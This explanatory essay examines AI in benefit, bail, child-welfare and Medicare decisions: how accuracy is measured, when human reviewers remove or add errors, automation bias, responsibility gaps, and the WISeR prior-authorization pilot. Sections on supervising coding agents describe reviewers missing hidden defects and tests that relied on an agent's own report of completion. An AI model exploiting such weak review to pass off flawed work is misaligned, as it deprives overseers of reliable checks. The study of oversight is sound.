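A model that can ask questions depends less on the file. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, a 2025 paper from Microsoft, describes a test using 304 difficult cases from a medical journal. Doctors and AI systems began each case with a short summary and had to ask for further details and tests. A system built on OpenAI's o3 model diagnosed 80% of the cases correctly, while 21 experienced doctors averaged 20% on the cases they tried. The doctors could not consult colleagues or look anything up, and journals publish such cases because they are unusual, so the gap would probably be smaller in an ordinary clinic. Every question in the test also got an answer, whereas a benefit claimant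 asked for a payslip might not reply or have one.

Both studies used models from 2025, and later models are much more capable. Their test scores are still an unreliable guide to how well they would do a particular job. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain that developers sometimes train models to do well on benchmarks, which favour tasks that are easy to grade. The three work at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and they tested models on their colleagues' work, such as designing graphics and planning research.

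*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Graded against that standard, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. These tasks are too different from benefit claims or loan applications to give an error rate for either. But models with similar benchmark results can still perform differently on real work, so an agency should test a model on the agency's own past cases before relying on it.

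### Accuracy against what, and for whom

An accuracy figure also depends on what counts as the right answer. Courts record missed hearings fairly reliably, but many crimes go unreported, and the number of arrests depends partly on how many police a district has. A model could therefore predict arrests better than a judge but crime worse. In the default-judgment study, the right answer was whatever at least two of three trained law students had decided, so the assistant's 93% measures how often it agreed with the majority.

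SNAP has a better standard because state auditors re-interview a random sample of households each month and collect new information about their circumstances. They can discover, for example, a job that the original file did not mention. An agency that measured a system's accuracy against these audits would count mistakes caused by missing context, while the same system could look almost perfect if the agency checked it only against the original files.

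Some decisions have no later outcome that would show whether they were right. In 2025, the legal scholars Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o a war-crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The judges gave precedent little weight and were swayed by a sympathetic portrait of the defendant, while the model followed precedent regardless of the portrait. Whether the model decided better depends on whether a judge should ever let sympathy affect how she applies a precedent.

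Training a model on factual descriptions can also make it stricter than people would be. *Judging facts, judging norms* compared people who described what they saw with people who decided whether it broke a rule. In one example, some people were asked whether a dog in a photograph looked aggressive, and others were asked whether it broke a ban on aggressive dogs. The descriptions implied more breaches than people found when asked about the ban directly, so a model trained on the descriptions will tend to find too many. Courts also use a factual answer to make a judgment when they rely on a prediction about reoffending to decide who deserves bail.

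The answer also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Ben-Michael and colleagues varied the harm of needless cash bail relative to that of a wrongful release. For missed court dates, the judge did better than the PSA if needless bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as a wrongful release. For violent crime, the judge did better even if needless bail was only 0.35 times as bad. Below these thresholds the results were inconclusive, and the PSA was not reliably better at any ratio from 0.01 to 100.

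Plain accuracy gives very little weight to rare cases. In the default-judgment study, 11 of the 204 cases had a defect serious enough for the court to refuse judgment. A reviewer who approved every case without opening it would have had the highest accuracy of all, at 95% (193 cases). The unaided students were right in only 81% of cases, although they caught about eight of the 11 serious defects.

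A system can also be accurate on average but less accurate for one group of people. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of 11 studies of bail scores. Most of the studies found similar accuracy for different racial groups, but three found lower accuracy for defendants of colour. People can also be unusual in ways that nobody records as a group, such as having had several short jobs or an employer that went bankrupt.

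Suppose a benefits agency receives 1,000 claims, and 50 of them come from people with unusual circumstances. The agency compares its officials with a decision system:

| | Wrong decisions by officials | Wrong decisions by the system |
|---|---|---|
| 950 ordinary claims | 95 (10%) | 38 (4%) |
| 50 unusual claims | 10 (20%) | 25 (50%) |
| All 1,000 claims | 105 (10.5%) | 63 (6.3%) |

The system makes 40% fewer mistakes overall than the officials, but it is two and a half times as likely as they are to make a wrong decision about people with unusual circumstances. If every mistake does the same harm, the agency should prefer the system. But someone with irregular work may have no savings, so she could lose her home if her claim is wrongly refused. If a mistake in an unusual claim does *k* times as much harm as one in an ordinary claim, the officials' total harm is 95 + 10*k* and the system's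 is 38 + 25*k*. The two are equal when *k* is 3.8. If *k* is higher, the officials do less harm even though they make more mistakes.

The agency would do better still, with only 48 mistakes, if the system decided the ordinary claims and officials decided the unusual ones. The agency would first have to recognise the unusual claims. It could use tax records to identify people with several employers, but the claim from the worker whose employer never paid her would look ordinary.

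## What a human reviewer catches and misses

An agency that cannot recognise unusual claims in advance could have an official check every decision the system makes. The official might phone the worker whose employer never paid her and discover that her wage record is wrong. But the official might also overrule the system in cases it got right.

### When review removes more errors than it adds

Whether review reduces errors depends on three rates. The system gets a share *e* of its decisions wrong. The reviewer detects and corrects a share *d* of those errors, and she wrongly overrides a share *f* of the correct decisions. Her work reduces the total number of errors only if

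e·d > (1 − e)·f

A human reviewer removes errors when she corrects the system's wrong decisions and adds errors when she overrides its correct ones. Suppose the system decides 10,000 cases and gets 5% of them wrong, and the reviewer detects and corrects 40% of the errors but wrongly overrides 3% of the correct decisions. She removes 200 errors (2% of all cases) and adds 285 (2.85%).

- Without her, there are 500 errors.
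- She corrects 200 of them and misses 300.
- She overturns 3% of the 9,500 correct decisions, which adds 285 errors.
- The total is now 300 + 285 = 585.

She leaves 97% of the correct decisions alone and still makes things worse, because there are 19 correct decisions for every wrong one. The more accurate the system, the more careful she has to be:

| System's error rate | Errors in 10,000 cases | Highest *f* at which review breaks even, if *d* is 40% |
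|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 10% |
| 5% | 500 | 2.1% |
| 1% | 100 | 0.4% |

A reviewer who approves everything without reading it, as patients accuse Cigna's doctors of doing with PxDx, has a *d* and an *f* of about zero, so paying her to review doesn't change the decisions.

The condition counts all errors equally. If the 200 errors she corrects are wrongful refusals of rent support and the 285 she adds are wrongful payments, her work still reduces total harm if a wrongful refusal does more than about 1.4 times as much harm as a wrongful payment. She could catch more errors by overriding more readily, but that would usually raise *f* as well. To raise *d* without raising *f*, she has to get better at telling right decisions from wrong ones, which takes more time, more skill or facts the system did not have.

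Her detection rate also depends on whether she finds the same cases difficult as the system does. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives a formula for the share of cases in which an error gets past both:

share that escapes = average error rate × average miss rate + covariance

The covariance is positive if the reviewer tends to miss a larger share of errors in the kinds of case where the system errs more often. Suppose half the cases are easy and half are hard. In easy cases the system errs 1% of the time and the reviewer would miss 10% of errors. In hard cases the system errs 9% of the time and she would miss 70%. A manager who multiplied the averages, 5% and 40%, would expect 2% of cases to end in an undetected error, but the true figure is 3.2%. Ghanem adds that someone who reads the machine's decision before forming a view no longer provides an independent check.

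### Automation bias

People with automation bias accept a system's output without checking it enough. They make omission errors when they overlook a problem because the system raised no alarm, and commission errors when they follow wrong advice despite evidence against it.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, looked for commission errors among 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. The percentage matters because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too little tumour. Two weeks later, the experts assessed the same images with an AI system's estimates on the screen. In each round, they had only ten seconds each for half of the images. The AI was a real system whose estimates were accurate on about half the images and often far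 from correct on the others.

With the AI's help, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. The researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. In 67 of the 560 assisted assessments, an expert switched sides to agree with the AI. Switching corrected a mistake 29 times and introduced one 38 times.

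Those 38 cases are about 7% of all the assisted assessments, and would be a larger share of the judgements that were correct to begin with. No group repeated the task without AI, so some people may have switched only because they don't always judge the same image the same way twice.

There were 19 of these reversals with the time limit and 19 without it. In these cases, the experts' final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points under time pressure, compared with 19.4 points without it. Nineteen cases in each condition are too few to be sure of the difference, though across the whole experiment the experts moved closer to the AI's estimate when they had less time.

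Few experts copied the AI's estimate. On average, their final estimate was roughly halfway between their own earlier one and the AI's, and they moved towards the AI's estimate even when it was wrong. Experts with more experience relied on the AI less.

### Rare errors, tired reviewers and lost practice

People are more likely to miss what they are searching for when it rarely appears. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and it worries those who run airport baggage checks. One explanation is that searchers who keep finding nothing give up sooner and want stronger evidence before they raise an alarm. In *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, warns that people who oversee automated decisions also become less vigilant if the system rarely fails.

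A more accurate system can therefore make the reviewer worse at finding errors, as well as leaving her fewer to find. Suppose the system's error rate falls from 5% to 1%, and her detection rate falls from 40% to 25% as a result. In 10,000 cases, she now catches 25 errors instead of 200. If she wrongly overrides more than about one in 400 correct decisions, she introduces more errors than she catches.

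Even a reviewer who never loses concentration has a reason to check less as errors become rarer. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models someone checking AI-written drafts. If a draft contains an error, she needs an average of five minutes to find it and ten to repair it, while a missed error wastes 600 minutes later. Checking is worthwhile only if more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. She should spend about nine minutes on each draft if 5% are wrong and about four if 2% are wrong. In both cases, about 0.85% of the finished drafts will still contain an error. Until the AI's error rate falls below that level, improving the AI saves her time but does not make the finished work more accurate.

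Lijo had an AI model check short financial briefs that each contained nine figures. When its instructions understated the error rate by a factor of ten, the model checked seven fewer figures per brief than when they gave the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. This shows that misplaced trust can reduce checking even in a reviewer that does not get tired or bored, but the test did not measure how people behave.

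Fatigue is a separate problem. An official who has read forty files may read the next one less closely, even if errors are common. Breaks and shorter shifts can help, but they do not make rare errors easier to spot.

Reviewers can also lose the skill they need. In *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper that both EDPS and later critics of human oversight rely on, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes over the routine work and leaves people with the hardest tasks, for which they get less practice. She also saw an irony in organisations installing a machine because it does the job better than the operator, then giving the operator the "impossible task" of checking that it does the job properly.

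Her argument is strongest when the operator and the machine have the same information. A benefits official who can phone the claimant has more.

### Green's case against oversight policies

By 2021, many governments were relying on human review to make algorithms safe. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies that called for such review, and raised two objections.

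Green argued that most research showed people could not do what oversight policies asked of them. They often rejected good advice and followed bad advice. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct about three times as often as they actually were. When American judges overrode risk scores, they often did so to jail people the algorithm would have released, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. The usual remedies did not help much. Explaining a recommendation could make people trust it more even when it was wrong, and training reduced automation bias but did not eliminate it.

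Green's other objection was that oversight policies make bad algorithms seem acceptable. A government that does not trust an algorithm to decide alone can promise that a person will check it, and use it anyway. If the checks do not work, the promise provides false reassurance and lets senior officials blame front-line staff for mistakes.

One of Green's examples is a Wisconsin case about COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. In 2016 the state's supreme court allowed judges to consider the score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld the defendant's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. Green pointed out that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no reason to show judges a score that cannot change any.

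Some of the evidence on judges may have another explanation, since a judge who overrides a recommendation to release someone may just be less willing to accept risk. Green also acknowledged contrary evidence, including a study in which child-welfare staff overrode many wrong scores, and experiments in which people did better if they made a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion.

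### What later studies found

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. A difference of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

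The result depended on who was better at the task. If the person was, adding AI produced a gain of 0.46 over the person alone. If the AI was, adding a person produced a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one research group:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
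| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

"When combinations of humans and AI are useful" found that a person made the final decision in over 95% of the systems it covered. It suggests that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when the AI is wrong. People who do little better than a coin toss at spotting fake hotel reviews have no good way of deciding when to overrule the AI.

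These experiments mostly predate current language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI, and found a similar pattern. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few studies tested the AI by itself. The law students who reviewed default judgments in Los Angeles also fit the pattern. The AI assistant made them more accurate, but only about as accurate as it was alone.

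An agency that already has a reasonably accurate system should compare how well the system performs alone and with a reviewer. A trial that compares officials who use the system with officials who don't could make the reviewer look useful even if she is adding errors.

The experiments may also underestimate what people could learn to do. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. A typical experiment lasted one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were correct. Only ten of the papers included conditions with this feedback. When the AI explained its advice but participants got no feedback, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.31. With both explanations and feedback, they did better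 by 0.30, although that estimate is uncertain and could be zero. No study had randomly assigned participants to get feedback or not, so something else about those experiments may explain the difference.

If feedback does help, many officials are badly placed to benefit from it, because they seldom learn how their decisions turned out.

Studies of American judges show that they can also change how they use an algorithm for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reports that adding bail recommendations to risk scores changed judges' decisions even though the underlying predictions stayed the same. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. The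 number of defendants who got into trouble before trial changed little, so public scrutiny made the judges follow the algorithm more without noticeably improving their decisions.

### Supervising coding agents

Software developers now review a great deal of work by AI agents. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an exploratory study, they begin overseeing an agent when they configure it and plan its task, and continue as they verify its work, mostly using improvised methods.

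*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such oversight works. The researchers gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with an agent that wrote the code. The code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it failed an automatic check, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it passed the check but had a hidden defect, such as a mistake that appeared only in an unusual case. The researchers had warned participants that the check covered only basic functions.

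Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden defects for which there were results. After 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five. They were about as confident when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed one, so a manager could not have used their confidence to decide which code to check again. Time was a better guide, since they spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it.

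Programming skill also seemed to matter, though the groups were small. The six beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%. People who often used AI agents did no better than those who seldom did.

A visible failure may have made participants more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are small and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. A third of the tasks in this experiment contained a hidden defect. If the low-prevalence effect applies to code, developers whose agents make fewer mistakes could miss a larger share of those mistakes.

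Participants fixed 18 of 35 hidden defects in the second half, compared with 10 of 36 in the first. Between the halves, the researchers showed them how their first three programs had performed. This feedback may explain the improvement, but practice could also explain it.

### Reviewers who caught the system's mistakes

The best field evidence for human review comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses public records to score each family's risk from 1 to 20. If the tool predicts a very high risk that a child will have to leave home, staff can decline to investigate only with a supervisor's approval.

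For some time the tool read certain records as zero, so staff saw scores that were too low or too high. Most of these scores were close to correct, but some were far off. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had done.

Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. They seem to have had good reason to investigate the first group more often, since social workers opened a case for more than half of the families they visited in that group and 15% in the second.

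Staff were less successful when the score was too high. They investigated 66% of all calls the tool flagged as mandatory, and still investigated 57% of those it flagged by mistake. Needing a supervisor's approval may have discouraged them from overriding these flags.

The staff had information that the score lacked. They knew what the caller had said, and they could open the county's records, which still held the family's correct history when the tool read it as zero. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who started later would do as well.

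This fault was easier to catch than many others because the correct information was only a few clicks away. By contrast, no record would have shown that the worker with the bankrupt employer was never paid.

Judges also have information that a risk score leaves out, but most do not seem to use it well. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines bail decisions in an American city where judges saw an algorithm's risk score and recommendation. The data run from October 2016 to March 2020, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have, and most did no better than if they had chosen cases to override at random. The other 10% improved on the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. The study offers some evidence that these judges made more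 use of relevant facts the algorithm did not have and were less likely to overreact to striking events.

An organisation could use results like these to decide who may override its system. But it would need many decisions from each reviewer, because someone with only twenty overrides could have a good record by luck. It would also have to find out what happened afterwards, which is difficult when a decision prevents the outcome.

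### The conditions for a real review

EDPS says that for their work to be more than a formality, reviewers need enough time, the relevant information, and the training and expertise to judge it. They also need a practical way to override the system and the authority to use it. Legal duties of human oversight are of little use if an employer doesn't give reviewers these things.

Poland's employment service shows that reviewers can have formal authority to change a decision but little practical ability to use it. From 2014 to 2019 the service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers were allowed to change the result, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or even banned changes because they feared questions from their superiors.

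Reviewers may also put their employer's interests ahead of fairness. EDPS describes experiments in which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had 1,400 professionals make hiring and lending decisions. Those who received AI advice were no more likely to follow it when the system was designed to be fair than when it was not, and they tended to put the company's interests first, a problem that more time would not have solved.

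Auditors sometimes judge a review by how often the reviewer agrees with the system. An audit of VioGén, which Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence, found that officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. EDPS treats this as a possible sign of uncritical reliance, but the figure is hard to interpret alone. The reviewer in the example of 10,000 cases overrode 485 decisions, so she also agreed with the system about 95% of the time, yet she added 85 errors. A perfect reviewer would have agreed 95% of the time too, but removed all 500 errors. Auditors have to check whether the overrides were right and whether the reviewer notices errors planted as a test.

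Human reviewers can make poor overrides even when they have legal training and full authority to disagree with the algorithm. The judges in the bail study had both, and 90% of them did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

EDPS also suggests that reviewers record their own decision before they see the system's, at least when the case is not urgent. This makes their first judgement independent of the system. If the organisation later establishes the right answer, it can tell how often seeing the system's decision led reviewers to fix a mistake and how often it led them to make one, and it can estimate *d* and *f* from their final decisions. But reviewers then have to work through the whole case themselves, which removes most of the time the system was supposed to save. An agency with 10,000 claims might have time to do this only for possible refusals and a random sample of the rest.

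## Who is responsible for the outcome

If a system's refusal turns out to be wrong, the official who signed it is easy to identify because her name is on it. But other people chose the software, the data and how many files she handles each day, and some of them may have been better placed to prevent the mistake.

### Six parts in one refusal

Take the worker whose employer reported her wages to the tax office and then went bankrupt before paying them. She applies for rent support, the software counts the wages as income, and an official signs the refusal.

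| | What they knew | What they could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators | That the agency would rely on tax records | The legal definition of income, and the agency's budget |
| Agency managers | How many files each official had to review, and what claimants complained about | The staffing, the deadlines, and whether to use the system at all |
| Software vendor | How often the system made mistakes in tests | The design, and what the agency heard about those mistakes |
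| Tax office, which supplied the data | What the employer had reported | Whether records from bankrupt employers carry a warning |
| Programmer | That the code treats reported wages as paid | The code, or at least the managers' ignorance of it |
| Reviewing official | What was in the file | This one decision, if she had time to phone the worker |

None of them knew that this worker had gone unpaid. The programmer knew about the assumption in the code but had never heard of her. The official could have phoned her but may not have known about the assumption.

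### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He preferred to judge officials one at a time, by asking whether their acts or omissions contributed to the result and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses them. A manager who had read forty complaints about unpaid wages would have a much weaker excuse than an official who saw one file. Thompson rejected blaming whoever is in charge for everything, including things that person could not have known about, and he rejected blaming the organisation as a whole, because that leaves no individual responsible.

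Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. The causes included programming errors, missing safety hardware, unhelpful error messages and a manufacturer that trusted its software too much, so no single mistake explained the injuries. Nissenbaum also criticized people for treating bugs as unavoidable and blaming the computer, and software companies for claiming ownership of their products while denying liability for them. One remedy she proposed was strict liability, which makes a producer pay for the harm its product causes even if nobody can prove the producer was careless.

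### The responsibility gap and its critics

Thompson's test works best if somebody could have foreseen the result. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that sometimes nobody can predict what a learning machine will do, because it changes its behaviour as it gathers data. Manufacturers and operators are normally held responsible for a machine because they understand and control it. Matthias thought it would be unfair to blame them for behaviour they could not predict, and that society would have to either give up such machines or accept a gap in responsibility.

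Matthias describes machines whose behaviour their makers and operators cannot predict. Robodebt, Australia's debt-recovery scheme, does not fit this description, because anyone could work out that dividing a year's wages by 26 would give the wrong fortnightly income for people with irregular jobs. A language model that reads claimants' letters fits it better, because nobody can tell in advance which letters it will misread.

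An agency can use tests to estimate how many mistakes there will be without predicting each one. Claimants can reasonably ask why it accepted that number and what it did to find the mistakes. Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that responsibility takes several forms, including owing people an explanation and facing sanctions, and that a new technology does not remove all of them at once. Peter Königs, in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), challenges those who fear responsibility gaps to explain when they occur and why they would be so bad.

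These replies do not mean that someone is to blame for every mistake. If an agency carefully chooses a system that makes fewer mistakes than its officials did, perhaps nobody deserves blame for the mistakes that remain. The agency still owes the worker her rent support and an explanation, and the system's average error rate would not explain why the agency refused her.

### Blame for the nearest person

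*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, argues that human operators can absorb blame much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. This protects the technology and the companies behind it. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots put the plane into a stall. Public accounts concentrated on the pilots' errors. The pilots did make errors, but other people had designed a job that gave them little practice at flying by hand at high altitude.

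Thompson worried that with so many people involved, nobody would be held responsible for the result. Elish worries that one person will be held responsible for too much of it, usually the person with the least control over the system.

An operator can also take the blame for a decision she had no chance to understand. Romanchuk and Bondar, who compared how fast software produces decisions with how fast people can check them, call this a responsibility vacuum. It exists when a decision has taken effect and nobody had both the authority to approve it and the capacity to verify it. By capacity they mean being able to work out, in the time available, what the decision was based on and how it might be wrong, so an expert with only a few seconds lacks it. Owens, Griffen and Damaraju had already used the term in 2025 to describe hospitals where it was unclear who was responsible for monitoring AI.

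Romanchuk and Bondar describe a company investigating a failure in code written by an AI agent. The engineer who approved the code points to the automated tests. The tests relied on the agent's report that it had finished, and the program coordinating the agents had checked only that the report arrived. Every part worked as designed, but nobody had understood the change. Unlike Matthias's responsibility gap, which requires a machine that people cannot predict, this responsibility vacuum can occur with simple software if the reviewer has no time to look at what it did.

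The definition considers only the people involved in each decision. Somebody also chose to give one engineer more changes than she could read, and that manager had the authority to do otherwise and enough time to do the division. Romanchuk and Bondar partly accept this, since they see three ways out, all of which require managers to act:

- Slow the software down until people can check its decisions.
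- Make someone answerable for a whole batch of decisions, or for the whole system.
- Let the system decide, and hold the organisation liable for what it does.

They acknowledge that with the third option there is still nobody who understands the individual decisions.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities, traditionally required advance approval for very few treatments. Doctors treated the patient and then sent the bill. On 1 January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began requiring more checks in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot, called Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR), is due to run until the end of 2031. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate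 Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* (2025) calls it one of the largest expansions of advance approval in traditional Medicare's history.

WISeR covers 13 services that CMS considers prone to fraud or waste, such as spinal steroid injections and electrical nerve stimulators. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) reports that CMS cited an estimate that waste accounts for about a quarter of American health spending. CMS also had some reason to hope for quick decisions. Its *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025) reports that some private health plans with similar technology could approve clear cases almost instantly.

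A different private company handles the reviews in each state. WEDI (2025), a health-data industry group, lists Cohere Health for Texas, Humata Health for Oklahoma, Genzeon for New Jersey, Innovaccer for Ohio, Virtix Health for Washington and Zyter for Arizona. A doctor sends the company a request with the patient's medical records. The company uses software and clinical staff to check the request against Medicare's existing coverage criteria, and CMS expects an answer within three days. A clinician must confirm every refusal. If a doctor treats the patient without asking first, the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

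One of the patients affected is Bill Curry, a cattle farmer in rural Oklahoma who drives two and a half hours to Oklahoma City every few months for an injection in his spine. Tahir (2026) reports in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* that when Curry arrived in February, he learned that he now needed approval. He had to come back about a month later for the injection, and the two round trips took ten hours in total.

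### What a refusal is worth

The companies earn nothing for approving a request. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) gives the method for calculating what they earn when they refuse one:

payment = typical cost × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The typical cost is Medicare's average spending on the treatment in that area. The discount is the share of claims for it that Medicare already refused as medically unnecessary in 2025. The quality multiplier is 100%, 95% or 90%, depending on the company's score for accuracy, timeliness and other measures. Suppose a treatment typically costs $2,000 and the discount is 10%. A company with a high score earns $450 for refusing it ($2,000 × 0.9 × 0.25), and one with the lowest score earns $405.

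The company gets no payment if the doctor resubmits the request within 120 days and succeeds, and it must return the money if a later appeal succeeds. It also pays for every review, so a careless refusal can lose it money. But some doctors and patients give up. If doctors and patients got eight out of ten wrongful refusals reversed, the company would still earn an average of $90 per wrongful refusal, before its costs. The quality penalty is also small. At the lowest multiplier, a company could offset the 10% cut by issuing about 11% more refusals that stand.

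CMS can impose stronger penalties. Its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* explains that the agency will audit decisions regularly and can withhold payment or remove a company from the pilot. CMS also argues that paying only once per patient and treatment, however often the doctor resubmits, encourages companies to get the first decision right.

### Backlogs and missing letters

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS in March 2026 for records of the pilot. EFF released about 1,000 pages in September, and *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced over 800 more in October.

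The records show that CMS knew about some of the problems before the launch. About a month beforehand, Innovaccer told the agency that its software lacked some functions and that testing was unfinished. The company cited changing requirements and too little time to test with doctors. CMS would not delay the start, so Innovaccer said it would automatically approve every request until the software was ready.

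Between January and March, CMS wrote to four of the six companies. Hanson quotes the letters:

- Genzeon had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter on 6 February, some of them for as long as 23 days.
- Innovaccer's online portal was still not working by 5 February, although CMS had already given the company an extra month. CMS threatened to withhold payments.
- Zyter had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients, CMS wrote on 27 February.
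- Virtix had sent blank or incomplete letters, according to a letter of 17 March, which also mentioned "denial patterns that raise questions".

Genzeon took "full responsibility" and said it had dealt with most of the causes. Zyter replied that it had joined about a month after the others, that the problems were technical and did not affect its clinical reviews, and that it was meeting the deadlines by 28 February. The October release contains no written replies from Virtix or Innovaccer. In slides for local doctors, published as the Ohio State Medical Association's *CMS WISeR Model* (2026), Innovaccer said it was handling far more work than it had projected, including 80 to 100 calls and messages every weekday. CMS also made Virtix submit a plan for meeting the 72-hour deadline, according to the law firm Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews*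 (2026).

One request went unanswered for 83 days, according to a status report EFF obtained. In an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington, procedures that once took about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to get approved.

Even when the decision is prompt, the doctor may have to wait for a required tracking number, which one of Medicare's regional contractors creates after the company forwards the request. This should take 24 to 36 hours, but one respondent to a survey about Innovaccer reported waiting over six weeks. According to Healthcare Dive, 31 House Democrats pointed out in a letter that CMS's turnaround times seem to exclude this wait.

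### Who makes Medicare's decisions now

The regional contractors used to review these claims themselves. In December 2025, four senators asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, whether CMS should have submitted the WISeR pilot to Congress before it took effect. The answer depended partly on whether the pilot only changed Medicare's procedures or also substantially affected the rights of doctors and patients.

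GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), issued on 12 May, concluded that WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" from the contractors to the companies. A contractor still formally pays or denies each claim but has to follow the company's decision. Medicare pays the contractors for the cost of their reviews, while the companies earn more when Medicare spends less. GAO reasoned that this difference in payment and the new technology could change which claims succeed, and that CMS should therefore have submitted the pilot to Congress.

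The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes CMS, had told GAO that its notice about the pilot was only guidance. It also argued that its pilots were voluntary and that WISeR did not change what Medicare covers. GAO replied that the pilot may have been voluntary for the companies but was not for doctors in the six states, who have to ask for approval or let a company review the claim before payment. GAO did not find that the companies were making worse decisions. It called the eventual effects unclear and noted that a clinician has to make the final decision to refuse.

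The released records do not answer that question either. Two companies refused over 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix refused more than it approved. But CMS chose these treatments because it thought many were unnecessary, and a company can refuse a request because documents are missing. Hanson notes that the letters do not show whether patients lost care they needed. According to EFF, little is known about how the companies' AI works or what data they trained it on. In June, House members complained in a letter published by the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026) that CMS had not released comprehensive data on the pilot.

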